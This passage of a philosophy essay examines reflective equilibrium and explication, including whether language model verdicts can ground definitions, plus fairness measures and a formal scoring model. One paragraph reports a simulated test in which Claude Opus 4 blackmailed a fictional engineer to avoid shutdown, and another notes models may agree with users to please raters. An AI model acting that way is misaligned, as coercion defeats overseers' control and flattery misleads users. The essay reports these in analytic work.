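Unlike Elgin, Michael DePaul gives initial judgments no priority over later ones. Someone who reads Marx or Nietzsche may undergo a moral conversion and reject most of their earlier beliefs, and DePaul sees no reason for the method to make this harder. Knight thinks the remaining disagreement is small, because nearly everyone lets later judgments override initial ones and they disagree only about whether to keep a weak presumption in favor of the initial ones. But that presumption has a role in definition that it lacks in moral conversion. While a convert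 doesn't have to show that their new outlook is a version of the old one, anyone who offers a replacement for "planet" has to show that it can serve the old concept's purposes.

### Whether the method needs intuitions

Many philosophers describe reflective equilibrium as a way of systematizing intuitions. If they are right, the method faces a serious problem, because experimental philosophers have argued that intuitions are unreliable and subject to many biases. R. M. Hare and Peter Singer had already objected in the 1970s that Rawls was trying to base moral principles on intuitions.

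Brun replies that commitments and intuitions are different things. Theories of intuition agree at least that a belief is not an intuition if the person holds it only because they consciously inferred it. A commitment can be held for that reason alone. A utilitarian may accept a controversial claim solely because it follows from utilitarian principles, and if they later start the process again, the claim will be among their initial commitments. A person can also have an intuition without being committed to it. A strict Kantian who has concluded that lying is always wrong may still feel that a particular lie is permissible. If they dismiss the feeling as misguided, it does not count against their theory. Brun concludes that the method would work even if there were no intuitions, though people who have them can use them as commitments.

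A critic can answer that this is true but doesn't help much in practice. People often decide whether a case falls under a concept by what seems obvious to them, and if such reactions are unreliable, calling them commitments does not make them more reliable. Brun does not try to answer this worry. He aims to show only that an attack on intuitions is not automatically an attack on the method. An inquirer who learns that people's verdicts on a certain kind of case depend on irrelevant details can give those verdicts less weight and carry on. But if all the verdicts behind a definition depend on such details, the definition has very little support, even if the method is sound.

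In *Reflective Equilibrium: Justification without Intuitions*, Christian Rettig makes a stronger claim than Brun, arguing that intuitions are non-inferential beliefs and that a method in which coherence provides the justification excludes such beliefs by definition. Brun's distinction between a belief's origin and its justification is a reason to doubt this, because a judgment can occur to someone without inference and later be justified by the principles that fit it.

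Brun's view is also more convenient for thinking about AI systems, because it avoids the question of whether a language model has intuitions. We need to know instead whether anyone is committed to the claims in its output.

### Verdicts that a language model produces

Suppose a user asks a language model to define "planet", and it supports its definition with several verdicts: Earth is a planet, but the Moon and Pluto are not. If the model wrote the definition first, these verdicts may merely follow from it, like the astronomer's verdict on the newly found body, in which case they add no support. The user can guard against this by asking for the verdicts in a separate conversation, before the model has given any definition there. This removes the influence of the new draft, though the model may still be applying a definition it learned in training.

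Rawls chose his conditions because they exclude common causes of human error, such as a financial stake in the answer or lack of sleep. A language model's errors have other causes, so they may remain even when the model appears to meet his conditions. Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, describes one common stage of training. Human raters rank a model's answers, developers train a second model to predict the rankings, and they then adjust the first model so that its answers score well. Brophy lists biased feedback and flaws in the scoring model among the weaknesses of this procedure. A model trained this way might agree with the user about Pluto because raters preferred agreeable answers.

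Rawls allowed steadiness over time as an alternative to confidence, and this part of his filter does apply to AI models. A user can test a model's steadiness by keeping the case fixed and changing only what ought to be irrelevant. They can ask "Is Pluto a planet?" and "Is it a mistake to call Pluto a planet?", put the question before or after one about Ceres, or mention in passing that they have always thought of Pluto as a planet. They also need to repeat the identical question many times, because models usually choose their words partly at random and can give different answers to the same prompt. If a model calls Pluto a planet in 10 out of 100 runs with the plain question, but in 40 out of 100 when the user has first expressed that opinion, the opinion has shifted the rate by 30 percentage points and the verdict is a poor starting point for a definition.

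Researchers can also look for variation on a much larger scale. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had earlier identified more than 3,000 distinct values in Claude's responses across 700,000 anonymized conversations. Its *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) compresses these values into four axes, one of which runs from emotional warmth to rigour, and uses 300,000 real conversations to compare where different Claude models fall on the axes and how this varies with language. The comparison shows a model's general leanings. But someone who wants to use the verdict on Pluto needs to know whether it changes when the question does. An average over real conversations does not show this, because a model could keep the same balance of warmth and rigour and still reverse its answer about a borderline case.

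Even a verdict that never changes may be wrong, since a bias can be consistent too. Five identical answers from one model all come from the same training, so they are closer to one person's judgment repeated by four others than to five independent judgments. Asking models from different companies helps somewhat, but those models may have learned from many of the same texts.

If a model's verdicts are steady, they describe a concept that the model applies consistently, though it may not be any person's concept. If they are not steady, there may be no single concept to explicate. Under Rechnitzer and Schmidt's minimum condition, a user can avoid both problems by reading the verdicts and deciding which ones to accept, at least as working hypotheses. The accepted verdicts are then the user's commitments, and the model is an informant whose testimony deserves as much weight as its reliability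 on such questions warrants.

### The user and the training text

Users can also supply the claims themselves, for example by telling the model to count Pluto as a planet and exclude moons. This is close to Carnap's first step, clarifying the explicandum. The concept then belongs to the user, or to a group the user speaks for, such as an astronomical society. This is the clearest of the sources, but the user has to say which claims are commitments and which are only suggestions, or the model may treat a passing remark as a commitment. If the model changed its verdict because the user stated an opinion, its agreement gives that opinion no independent support.

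When the user supplies no judgments, the model's verdicts depend largely on patterns in its training text, which Brophy describes as vast, messy and contradictory. This text might seem to give the model access to the public's concept, which some philosophers would welcome. Alice Baderin (2017) argues in *Reflective Equilibrium: Individual or Public?* that public opinion is a better source of considered judgments about cases than philosophers' opinions, because the public's judgments are less affected by prior commitment to principles.

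But training text overrepresents people who write a lot, and it includes official definitions and philosophers' theories alongside casual remarks. Writers before 2006 called Pluto a planet, and many later ones report that it no longer counts as one. A model trained on texts from both periods may mix two concepts that astronomers would keep apart. A later writer who denies that Pluto is a planet may also simply be applying the International Astronomical Union's definition. An inquirer may still start from that verdict, since Brun allows commitments that come from an older theory, but shouldn't cite it as independent evidence that the Union chose well. Baderin values public opinion for the judgments people make without a principle in mind, and a model's output doesn't show which of its verdicts come from such judgments.

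### The developer's values and Anthropic's constitution

Developers also train models towards particular values. This can greatly affect a model's verdicts about "harm", "fairness" or "poverty", where people's verdicts depend partly on what they care about, though it probably matters little for "planet". To the extent that a model's verdicts follow these values, the concept being explicated is the developer's, even if the user thinks it is their own.

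Anthropic describes in detail the values it wants its models to have in the January 2026 version of *Claude's Constitution*. It hopes that Claude will reach "a certain kind of reflective equilibrium" about its central values, meaning that Claude, on careful reflection, finds that it genuinely endorses the values in the document. Anthropic's reason is that values merely imposed by others tend to be brittle and can crack under pressure.

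This differs from what Goodman and Brun mean by the term. In their method, inquirers start from their own commitments, whereas Anthropic starts with values it has written down and hopes the model will come to endorse them. Anthropic is also concerned with Claude's character, not with defining a term. It does make some adjustments in response to its models, since it asks current models for feedback, wants to know if Claude disagrees after reflection, and expects to revise the document. Brophy complained in 2025 that the constitutions used in this kind of training were fixed, so nobody revised the principles in light of particular judgments. Anthropic's plans partly address that complaint, although people at the company still decide what to change.

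A model's endorsement of these values is also weak evidence that they are good. The document plays a crucial role in training, and Anthropic writes that its content "directly shapes Claude’s behavior". If training would lead a model to endorse the values whether or not they were good, its endorsement is like the agreement of the thousand people who would have accepted p even if it were false. The same applies to a verdict about fairness that a model produces because of those values. The verdict may be sensible, but the model's agreement gives its developer no new reason to accept it.

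Training may also fail to produce the intended values. Brophy recalls a simulated test in May 2025 in which Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down, although its developer had trained it to be harmless. People can show a commitment by what they do as well as by what they say. If we apply the same standard to models, a model's answer to a question about blackmail is not enough to establish its commitments. We can't infer from one simulation under unusual pressure how the model behaves in ordinary use, but the result does show that a developer's published values are an imperfect guide to its models' verdicts and actions.

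Rawls's condition about gain and loss matters again here because a model's developer may well have a stake in how people define "harm", even if the model has none. Anthropic acknowledges that it has a commercial incentive that might affect which traits it brings out in Claude. On Rechnitzer and Schmidt's approach, this is a reason to look harder at verdicts that suit the developer, and to give them up more readily when they conflict with judgments from people who have nothing to gain. It is not a reason to discard every verdict that the training has influenced.

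A single verdict can have several of these sources. A model may answer that a family is not poor because many texts use an official income threshold, because the user hinted at that answer, and because its developer trained it to avoid politically contentious claims. Nobody can separate these influences by reading the answer. But users can write down their own verdicts first, then ask the model about the same cases without revealing their own. Where the verdicts differ, users have to decide whether the model's verdict reflects a consideration they missed or a concept they do not share.

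## What theoretical aims and background theories contribute

Before modern zoology, people might all have agreed that trout, whales and seals are fish and that cows are not. These judgments would already fit the principle "a fish is an animal that lives in water", so they would give no one a reason to exclude whales. Zoologists excluded whales anyway, because they wanted a concept of fish that would let them state many generalizations.

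Baumberger and Brun call aims of this kind the "key driver" of equilibration. People's initial commitments rarely add up to a systematic account of a subject, so someone who wants such an account has to keep revising them. Someone who only needs the concept for everyday use could stop once their judgments were consistent.

### How an aim overrules a judgment

By excluding whales, zoologists give up a few firm judgments and gain many generalizations. As in the tea example, such a gain is a reason to give up the judgments, though not a conclusive one. Suppose a zoologist shortened the definition of "piscis" to "cold-blooded vertebrate". The new principle would be simpler and would cover more animals, but frogs and lizards would now count as fish. The zoologist would have to give up many more firm judgments and would also lose the generalizations about gills, and the simpler principle wouldn't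 justify those losses.

Simplicity and scope are properties of theories, not of single judgments, so an inquirer can't dismiss a case just because it is awkward. They have to produce a theory that does better on these measures without it, and other people can then check whether it does.

### General aims and particular jobs

Some aims, including simplicity, precision, explanatory power and wide scope, matter in almost any inquiry. Others are specific to one field. Logicians often want a theory to be decidable, meaning that a mechanical procedure can determine whether any given inference is valid. Biologists may want a concept that helps them identify causal mechanisms.

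A concept can also have a particular role within a theory. Brun mentions that Carnap, in *Meaning and Necessity*, wanted an explicatum of necessary truth that he could use to explicate further concepts, such as entailment and factual truth. Even a short and exact definition of necessary truth would be useless to him if he couldn't build the others on it. Such roles are easier to check than general virtues like simplicity, because readers can see whether the further definitions work but may argue about which of two theories is simpler.

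How exact a concept needs to be depends on the task. De Benedetto (2023) reads Carnap as saying, in his reply to Strawson, that a concept is exact enough or too inexact only relative to some goal. Not every concept needs to be as exact as a scientific one, and Queloz (2026) proposes a step of "practical clarification" to determine when a concept needs scientific exactness and when it needs social utility.

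Aims conflict, so an inquirer has to decide which ones count, how much weight to give each, and how much of one to give up for another. Baumberger and Brun illustrate this with computer models of social segregation, in which simulated residents follow rules about where to live. A researcher who wants to understand the basic mechanisms needs a simple model that applies to many cities, and can accept imprecise predictions for each. To predict segregation in one area, a researcher needs as much detail as the prediction requires, even if the model becomes very complicated.

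Some invented numbers show how much the weights matter. Suppose the simple model scores 0.9 for simplicity and 0.4 for precision, and the detailed model scores 0.3 and 0.8. If simplicity has weight w and precision has weight 1 − w, the totals are:

simple model: 0.9w + 0.4(1 − w) = 0.4 + 0.5w

detailed model: 0.3w + 0.8(1 − w) = 0.8 − 0.5w

The simple model scores higher overall if w is greater than 0.4, and the detailed model does if w is smaller, so researchers who agree on every score could still choose different models. The formal model by Beisbart, Betz and Brun uses explicit weights like w, but in ordinary inquiries nobody can specify them in advance. An inquirer may know that they shouldn't sacrifice much precision for simplicity without knowing how much is too much. On Baumberger and Brun's account, inquirers find this out as they go, by deciding on particular adjustments whose effects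 are small enough to survey.

### Are aims just more commitments?

A sceptic will say that this only moves the problem, because the inquirer started with unjustified judgments and has now added a taste for simplicity that is also unjustified. Elgin does group aims with claims about the subject, in one "account" that the inquirer has to bring into equilibrium. Baumberger and Brun separate them because they have different roles. Simplicity is a standard for assessing a theory of fish rather than a claim about fish, so no theory of fish has to imply it. The distinction is useful, but it doesn't answer the sceptic, because the aims are still something the inquirer starts with.

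Their better answer is that inquirers can revise aims too. A modeller may accept a small loss of precision after discovering that it allows a much simpler model. Background theories can also support or undermine an aim. Statisticians know, for example, that a model with too many adjustable parameters tends to fit random variation in past data and to predict new data badly, which is a reason to value simplicity when the purpose is prediction. An inquirer who doubts the value of simplicity can even examine it in a separate inquiry, with its own commitments and principles.

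But if aims are revisable, a proposer can revise them to suit the result. Someone whose definition is too narrow can announce that scope never mattered much. Commitments have some protection against this, because the inquirer must respect the initial ones. Baumberger and Brun state no matching requirement for aims. In their account, most of the protection comes from the objective of the inquiry, since the weights given to aims may change only in ways that suit that objective. A modeller who set out to predict segregation in one area can't stop caring about precision just because the model lacks it. They can change the objective, but then they should admit that they are answering a different question. The sceptic is therefore right about the objective, which is a starting point that judgments about cases can't supply.

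### Background theories

In wide reflective equilibrium, which the philosopher Norman Daniels developed in a 1979 paper, inquirers also use what they know about other subjects. They check whether the commitments and principles they are examining fit background theories that they aren't currently examining.

Baumberger and Brun describe a decision theorist who wants a theory of rational preferences. One of her commitments is that it is irrational to prefer apples to prunes, prunes to pears and pears to apples. A theory of rational action can support this commitment with a Dutch book argument, which shows that a person's attitudes would lead them to accept a series of deals that is certain to lose them money. Suppose someone with these preferences has an apple. They would pay a cent to swap it for a pear, another cent to swap the pear for a prune, and a third to swap the prune for an apple,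 which leaves them with the fruit they started with and three cents less.

How much this adds depends on why the decision theorist accepts the theory of rational action. Daniels required a significant part of the support for a background theory, though not all of it, to be independent of the judgments the principles systematize. If her theory of action merely summarized her judgments about circular preferences, any principle that fitted those judgments would also fit the theory, so the theory would not rule out any more principles. If the theory went beyond those judgments, it could conflict with a principle, but it would have no evidence behind it that the principle lacked. If she instead accepts the theory because of her beliefs about waste and self-defeating plans in general, it could have contradicted her judgments about fruit, so its agreement with them provides some support.

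The same test applies to "planet". Mechanics predicts which bodies are massive enough to clear their orbits, and the evidence for mechanics comes from moons, comets and spacecraft, so it doesn't depend on anyone's view of whether Pluto is a planet. An astronomer can therefore use mechanics to argue that the orbit-clearing condition marks a real difference in how bodies behave. A "theory of true planethood" derived from the list of eight accepted planets would fit the definition just as well but add no support for it.

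Background theories can also concern the judgments themselves. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, use them in place of a filter like Rawls's. Whether intuitions or memories are reliable on some topic is partly an empirical question, which a general account of justification can't settle in advance. An inquirer who relies on intuitions should therefore include a theory of when they are reliable and use it to decide which ones to reject. The same goes for perception and testimony.

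Peter Singer objected in 2005 that if a background theory may overturn any moral intuition, wide reflective equilibrium is no longer a distinctive account of justification. It seems to require only that people consider everything and believe what seems best. Beisbart and Brun reply that the account still excludes a good deal, including every view on which some starting points are beyond doubt. They add that it doesn't have to specify which intuitions are credible, just as reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, doesn't have to list the reliable processes. This answers Singer's objection, but it means that which intuitions are credible depends mostly on the particular background theories. Two people who judge the same definition against different theories of intuition may both follow the method and still disagree about which cases count.

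Background theories need justification too, and on this view they get it from a reflective equilibrium in which they are the theories being examined. This seems to threaten their independence, since in the end everything supports everything else. Baumberger and Brun say only that, for the purposes of a given inquiry, people treat the background as independently justified to some degree. That meets Daniels's requirement if the support actually comes from other evidence, but not if a chain of theories leads back to the judgments being tested. The inquirer can find this out only by following the chain.

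### Is the method conservative?

Dutilh Novaes and Geerdink (2017) suggest in *The dissonant origins of analytic philosophy* that reflective equilibrium is more conservative than explication. The chapter contrasts two founders of analytic philosophy, G. E. Moore, who treated common-sense beliefs as legitimate by default, and Bertrand Russell, who left more room to revise them. It then traces this tension through the dispute between Carnap and Strawson to the present. In *Carnapian explication and ameliorative analysis*, Dutilh Novaes places explication on the revisionary side and compares it with Sally Haslanger's ameliorative analysis, a method for working out what concept people ought to have for a given purpose. On this view, both methods can produce better versions of everyday concepts and so contribute to social reform.

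Brun replied that Carnap's similarity requirement already makes explication conservative in the same way as reflective equilibrium, which might seem closer to Moore because it begins with what people already accept.

In the fish example, agreement alone gave people no reason to exclude the whales, so the charge has some force against Goodman's best-known description, which mentions little besides agreement. Once theoretical aims count as reasons, an inquirer can exclude the whales for exactly the reason Carnap gave. Despite the charge, Geerdink (2019), in *Progress in Philosophy*, calls reflective equilibria the best epistemic result that philosophical practice can achieve.

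Brun's answer concerns how much change the method permits, and people may change less than that. *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium* discusses the worry that people will not make large, necessary revisions unless something outside their view prompts them to, while the method, as usually understood, takes what they already think as its input. Observations and background theories can provide this outside prompt, but only if the inquirer looks for them. An inquirer who makes one small adjustment at a time may also never reach a concept that someone else would have proposed directly. Simulations can test how much people's starting points limit their revisions.

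### Choosing what to measure

The effect of purposes is easiest to see when a definition has to produce a number. For example, before a bank uses an AI system to decide on loans, an assessor may have to report whether the system is fair. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025), in *Measuring the right thing*, ask how to justify choosing one measure of fairness over another. They distinguish a concept, such as fairness, from its more specific interpretations, or conceptions. They propose that the assessor first ask why people need the concept, then select the conception that best serves that purpose in the setting, and then derive a measure from it.

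The assessor can't avoid the choice by requiring the system to do well on every measure. Suppose two groups of 100 people apply for loans, and 80 people in the first group and 50 in the second would repay. Three plausible requirements are that the bank approve the same share of each group, the same share of those in each group who would repay, and the same share of those in each group who would default. To meet the last two, the bank must approve some share t of the people who would repay and some share f of those who would default, with t and f the same for both groups. It then makes 80t + 20f loans in the first group and 50t + 50f in the second. The first requirement makes these numbers equal, which is possible only if t = f. The bank would then approve people who would default at the same rate as people who would repay, which is no better than choosing at random.

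Buijsman and Veluwenkamp describe an earlier argument by Buijsman that uses Rawls's theory of justice to choose between these measures. Rawls allowed some inequalities if they benefit the worst off, so the assessor should look at the error that hurts those people most. Simulations by Liu and colleagues showed that equal approval rates can harm a disadvantaged group, because the bank gives people in that group loans they can't repay. For loans, then, the assessor should compare how often the bank lends to people in each group who can't repay. In medical diagnosis, the worst error may be missing an illness, so the assessor would need a different measure. In hiring, Rawls's demand for fair equality of opportunity takes priority, so the assessor should ask whether an applicant's social background affects their chance of getting the job.

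Insurance gives a still sharper contrast. Joachim Baumann and Michele Loi derive two conceptions of fairness from the idea that insurance exists to spread costs. Under risk solidarity, everyone shares the risks equally, as in health insurance schemes with a fixed premium. Under chance solidarity, people who face similar risks share the cost of bad luck, as in most car insurance. Suppose two equally large groups of drivers have expected claims of 300 and 500 euros a year per person. Ignoring the insurer's costs, risk solidarity sets both premiums at 400 euros, while chance solidarity sets them at 300 and 500. Someone may feel that a fair insurer would charge both groups the same. An assessor who adopts chance solidarity for car insurance has a reason to overrule that judgment there, but can keep it for health insurance.

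The procedure runs in one direction, from function to conception to measure, much like Carnap's official account of explication. One of the paper's examples shows that this isn't enough. A company could fill its jobs by lottery, which would give all applicants an equal chance, but Buijsman and Veluwenkamp remark that this "feels far from fair". They therefore add a second concept, procedural fairness, which requires decisions based on merit. In effect, they use a judgment about a case to correct a conception that a general purpose had seemed to support, as in reflective equilibrium.

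The purpose also has to be specific enough to decide between conceptions. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp suggest that the main function of fairness is to guide people's dealings with one another in a way that promotes social harmony and trust. A defender of equal premiums and a defender of risk-based premiums could both appeal to that function. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp acknowledge that the two conceptions can lead to different outcomes, since the least advantaged may be better off if others subsidize their risks, and they expect the choice to remain difficult. They recommend that assessors disclose which conception they adopted and why.

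Disclosing the choice opens it to criticism but doesn't show when the assessor made it. The paper's discussion of greenwashing, in which companies publish only the environmental figures that make them look good, suggests why the timing matters. A company that has already seen its results can pick a favourable measure and then find a purpose to justify it. If the assessor records the purpose and the conception before anyone calculates the figures, the company can still argue for a change, but it has to do so openly.

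## The adjustment process as an algorithm

Brun's informal account leaves open how much weight simplicity should get and how far a revised concept may move from the old one. Beisbart and colleagues had to answer both questions, at least provisionally, because a computer cannot carry out vague instructions. Their model replaces words such as "agreement" and "respect" with numbers, and a program then makes the revisions. A few earlier writers had formalized coherence, the mutual fit of a set of claims, but they did not separate an inquirer's commitments from the theory meant to systematize them. Their models therefore could not represent how each changes in response to the other.

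### Sentences, arguments and states

The modeller first writes down a sentence pool, a finite list of sentences relevant to the topic, together with the negation of each. A pool about fish might contain "whales are fish" and "whales are not fish". The modeller also lists arguments whose premises and conclusions come from the pool. The program takes the validity of each argument as given.

The modeller can add background knowledge at this point. For example, "whales are fish" conflicts with "all fish have gills" only because whales have no gills. The modeller can build in that fact by listing an argument from the first sentence to the negation of the second. Beisbart and colleagues describe their model as one of narrow reflective equilibrium, but suggest adding background knowledge in this way as a simple method of making it wider. The pool and the arguments stay the same throughout a run.

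The inquirer's commitments are a set of sentences from the pool. For each sentence, the inquirer can accept it, accept its negation or take no view. They can't accept both a sentence and its negation, but they can hold commitments that conflict only because of an argument that links them, as people often do before they have thought a subject through. With seven sentences and three options for each, there are 3⁷ = 2,187 possible sets of commitments.

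A theory is also a set of sentences from the pool, and its members are its principles. Any sentence can be a principle, even "trout are fish". Unlike the commitments, a theory must be consistent with all the arguments. Its content is everything that follows from its principles, including the principles themselves. The inquirer's state at any moment consists of a set of commitments and a theory.

### Three measures and one score

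Account measures how well the theory fits the commitments. For each sentence in the pool, the program compares the commitments with the theory's content and adds a penalty if they don't match. Faithfulness works the same way, but compares the initial commitments with the current ones.

| For one sentence and its negation | Account: commitments compared with theory's content | Faithfulness: initial commitments compared with current ones |
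|---|---|---|
| The two conflict | 1 | 1 |
| Only the first takes a view | 1 | 1 |
| Only the second takes a view | 0.3 | 0 |
| They agree, or neither takes a view | 0 | 0 |

The penalty of 0.3 applies when the theory implies something the inquirer has not yet accepted, which gives the inquirer a reason to accept the theory's consequences. Faithfulness has no such penalty, because adding new commitments does not abandon any of the old ones.

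If N is the number of sentences in the pool, not counting negations, and d and e are the total penalties for account and faithfulness, then:

account: A = 1 − (d/N)²

faithfulness: F = 1 − (e/N)²

Systematicity depends only on the theory. If the theory has p principles and its content has c sentences, then:

systematicity: S = 1 − ((p − 1)/c)²

A theory with no principles scores 0. A theory with three principles and a content of six sentences scores 1 − (2/6)², or about 0.89, and one with two principles and a content of seven sentences scores about 0.98. Any theory with exactly one principle scores 1, however little follows from it. By this measure, a theory whose only principle is "Trout are fish" is therefore as systematic as one whose only principle is a definition that settles every sentence in the pool.

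Because of the squares, small departures lower account only slightly, and larger ones lower it disproportionately more. In a pool of seven, one full mismatch lowers account by 1/49 (about 0.02), and two lower it by 4/49 (about 0.08). Beisbart and colleagues explain this effect. But Freivogel and Cacean (2024) point out in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* that nothing in the model motivates the square, and also test versions without it.

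The overall score of a state, which the paper calls the achievement function, is a weighted sum:

Z = αA·A + αS·S + αF·F

The three weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. Beisbart and colleagues use 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness in their examples. rethon's *Abstract and Core Classes*, the documentation for a Python version of the model, lists the same numbers as defaults. Beisbart and colleagues do not argue that these weights are right, and they leave open whether the method should fix them, whether they should vary with the topic, or whether each inquirer may choose them. Within the model, the old dispute about whether reflective equilibrium is too conservative is partly a dispute about how large αF, the weight for faithfulness, should be.

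### The two revision rules

The inquirer starts with the initial commitments and an arbitrary theory, then alternates between two steps. In the first, they keep their commitments and adopt whichever theory gives the highest Z. Faithfulness does not depend on the theory, so this step trades off account against systematicity. In the second, they keep the theory and adopt whichever set of commitments gives the highest Z, trading off account against faithfulness. If several options tie for the highest Z, the inquirer keeps the current one if it is among them and otherwise picks one of them at random. The run stops when neither step changes anything.

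One of the paper's test cases, which has seven sentences labelled a to g, shows why this can take more than one round. Sentence a entails c, d, e and not-f, while b entails e, f, g and not-d. The inquirer starts committed to c, d, e, f and g. Either a or b would systematize some of these commitments, but no consistent theory can contain both.

The inquirer first adopts a theory with two principles, b and c, chosen at random over the mirror-image theory, a and g, which scores equally well. They then give up their commitment to d, so that the theory fits their commitments perfectly. In the next theory step, the inquirer drops c as a principle because a single principle is more systematic. This raises the weighted score for systematicity by 0.011 and lowers the weighted score for account by only 0.007. In the first theory step, the same simplification would have lowered the account score by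 0.030, because the theory already fitted the commitments less well and mismatches are squared, so each further mismatch lowers the score more. Finally, the inquirer gives up their commitment to c, since the theory no longer implies it. Another round changes nothing.

The decision to give up c as a commitment is very close, because it gains about 0.007 in weighted account and loses about 0.006 in weighted faithfulness. If faithfulness had a weight of 0.12 and systematicity 0.53, the inquirer would keep c. In this case, the squares mainly affect the steps the inquirer takes. Without them, the inquirer would choose a single principle immediately and could reach the same final state in one round.

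These steps are much more drastic than the adjustments Goodman described. At each step, the inquirer considers every possible theory or every possible set of commitments, and may change many sentences at once. Beisbart and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic and suggest limiting the inquirer to one change of commitment per step. rethon includes a version with this kind of limit. With a pool of seven sentences, the inquirer then compares 15 sets of commitments at each step, counting the current one, instead of 2,187. The scoring formulas stay the same, because the model defines a good state separately from the rules for finding one.

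### Why every run stops

Beisbart and colleagues prove that the adjustment process in their model cannot go back and forth indefinitely, giving up a judgment for the sake of one principle and later restoring it for the sake of another. This could happen in an informal inquiry.

Every run must end at a fixed point. Each step selects the option with the highest Z, and keeping the current theory or commitments is always an option, so Z never falls. The number of states is also finite. With seven sentences, there are at most 2,187 sets of commitments and no more theories than that, which makes fewer than five million pairs. A run that never stopped would therefore have to return to an earlier state, with Z staying the same throughout the loop. But under the tie rule, the inquirer makes a change only if it raises Z, so no such loop can begin.

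The proof holds only if the initial commitments, the weights and the pool stay fixed. If the inquirer could change the weights halfway through, a state they had rejected under the old weights might score best under the new ones, and the run could repeat the same states without ever stopping. The proof also shows only that the run stops, and it can stop in a poor state if no single step leads to a better one.

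Beisbart and colleagues also prove that for every best-scoring state, which they call a global optimum, there is a run that reaches it. In the proof, the inquirer starts with the commitments that the optimum contains, so someone who starts elsewhere can't learn from it how likely they are to reach a global optimum.

### Whales, gills and a scored definition

The following example is original. It uses the formulas of Beisbart and colleagues with a new pool of seven sentences:

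- s1: Whales are fish.
- s2: Sharks are fish.
- s3: Trout are fish.
- s4: Fish are animals living wholly in water.
- s5: Fish are cold-blooded aquatic vertebrates with gills.
- s6: All fish have gills.
- s7: No fish suckles its young.

Sentences s4 (the water definition) and s5 (the gill definition) are rival definitions, so each covers everything that meets its description. Given ordinary facts about the animals, the water definition entails s1, s2 and s3, and the gill definition entails s2, s3, s6 and s7. Since whales have no gills and suckle their young, s1 entails not-s6 and not-s7.

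Reversing these arguments gives further consequences. The gill definition entails that all fish have gills, and therefore that whales are not fish and the water definition is wrong. The water definition likewise rules out the gill definition, so each definition settles all seven sentences. The weights in the example are 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, which gives more weight to account and less to systematicity than the paper does.

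Suppose the inquirer starts with only the three classifications, s1, s2 and s3. The water definition agrees with all of them and takes a view on four other sentences, so its account penalty is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. Account is 1 − (1.2/7)², or about 0.971. Systematicity is 1, because there is one principle, and faithfulness is 1, because the inquirer has not yet changed any commitments. The score is:

Z = 0.55 × 0.971 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.984

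The gill definition conflicts with "whales are fish", which raises its penalty to 2.2 and lowers its score to 0.946. A theory that lists s1, s2 and s3 as principles fits the commitments slightly better than the water definition, but its systematicity is only 0.89, so it scores 0.952. The inquirer adopts the water definition and then accepts everything that follows from it, including that not all fish have gills. They have given up no commitments, the theory now fits their commitments perfectly, and Z rises to 1.

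Suppose the inquirer is also committed from the start to s6, that all fish have gills. Their commitments then contain a hidden contradiction, because whales have no gills. Each definition now conflicts with one commitment, so the definitions tie. If the inquirer also starts out committed to s7, that no fish suckles its young, the water definition conflicts with two commitments and the gill definition with only one.

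| Initial commitments | Water definition, first theory step | Gill definition, first theory step | Final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1, s2, s3 | 0.984 | 0.946 | Water definition, Z = 1 |
| s1, s2, s3, s6 | 0.959 | 0.959 | Either, at random, Z ≈ 0.998 |
| s1, s2, s3, s6, s7 | 0.924 | 0.971 | Gill definition, Z ≈ 0.998 |

In the last case, the inquirer adopts the gill definition. Keeping "whales are fish" would then lower weighted account by 0.55/49, or about 0.011, while giving it up would lower weighted faithfulness by only 0.10/49, or about 0.002. So the inquirer gives it up and accepts that whales are not fish. No other state scores as high, and the next round changes nothing.

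The result also holds under the paper's own weights. Beisbart and colleagues prove that if two settings of the weights have the same best-scoring states for a given start, then so does every mixture of the two. The same is true of the path a run takes, as long as the run involves no random choices. The gill definition therefore wins in the third case for every mixture of (0.55, 0.35, 0.10) and (0.35, 0.55, 0.10). Someone who doubts the exact weights can check a whole range by testing its corners.

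The inquirer excludes whales, as the zoologists did, but for a different reason. In Carnap's account, zoologists excluded whales because the new concept let them state more generalizations. Here both definitions have a systematicity of 1, so this measure does not favour either. The gill definition wins only because it conflicts with fewer of the initial commitments. Systematicity helps exclude piecemeal theories, such as the list of three classifications, but does not distinguish between short definitions.

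The result also depends on how the modeller divides up the subject. If the modeller adds "dolphins are fish" and "porpoises are fish" to the pool and to the initial commitments, with the same kinds of arguments as for whales, the gill definition conflicts with three commitments and the water definition with two. The water definition then scores higher in the first step, by 0.954 to 0.912, and whales stay fish. A zoologist would regard the three classifications as one mistake about one group of mammals, but the formula counts them as three commitments. Carnap's criterion of fruitfulness had the same problem because it counted generalizations.

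The scores are useful for ranking states under the same weights and pool, but they are a poor measure of how good any one state is. In the third case, the inquirer could give up everything except "trout are fish" and adopt that sentence as their whole theory. Account and systematicity would both be 1, faithfulness would be about 0.67, and Z would be 0.967. This is an absurd account of fish, yet its Z is only 0.031 lower than the gill definition's.

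### Best-scoring states and full equilibrium states

A best-scoring state may not be one that people would call an equilibrium. If we swap the weights in the third fish case, so that account has 0.10 and faithfulness 0.55, the inquirer still adopts the gill definition, but giving up "whales are fish" now lowers the score more than keeping it does. The inquirer ends up with a contradiction between a definition that excludes whales and a commitment that includes them, yet no state scores higher under these weights.

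Beisbart and colleagues therefore also require a reflective equilibrium state to have the highest possible Z and a theory consistent with its commitments. A full equilibrium state must also have the highest possible Z, but its theory must entail all the commitments and nothing else. The final states in the fish table are full equilibrium states. The final state with the swapped weights is neither kind.

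A run can also stop before it reaches the best score. Freivogel and Cacean picture the possible states as squares on a chessboard, with one row for each theory and one column for each set of commitments. Finding the best state would require seeing the whole board, but under the revision rules an inquirer can see only one row or one column at a time. Suppose their current square scores 0.90, the best alternative in its row scores 0.80, and the best in its column scores 0.85. They will stay there even if a square in another row and column scores 0.95. In an ordinary inquiry, this would be a person whose definition and judgments support each other so well that they cannot improve either without also changing the other.

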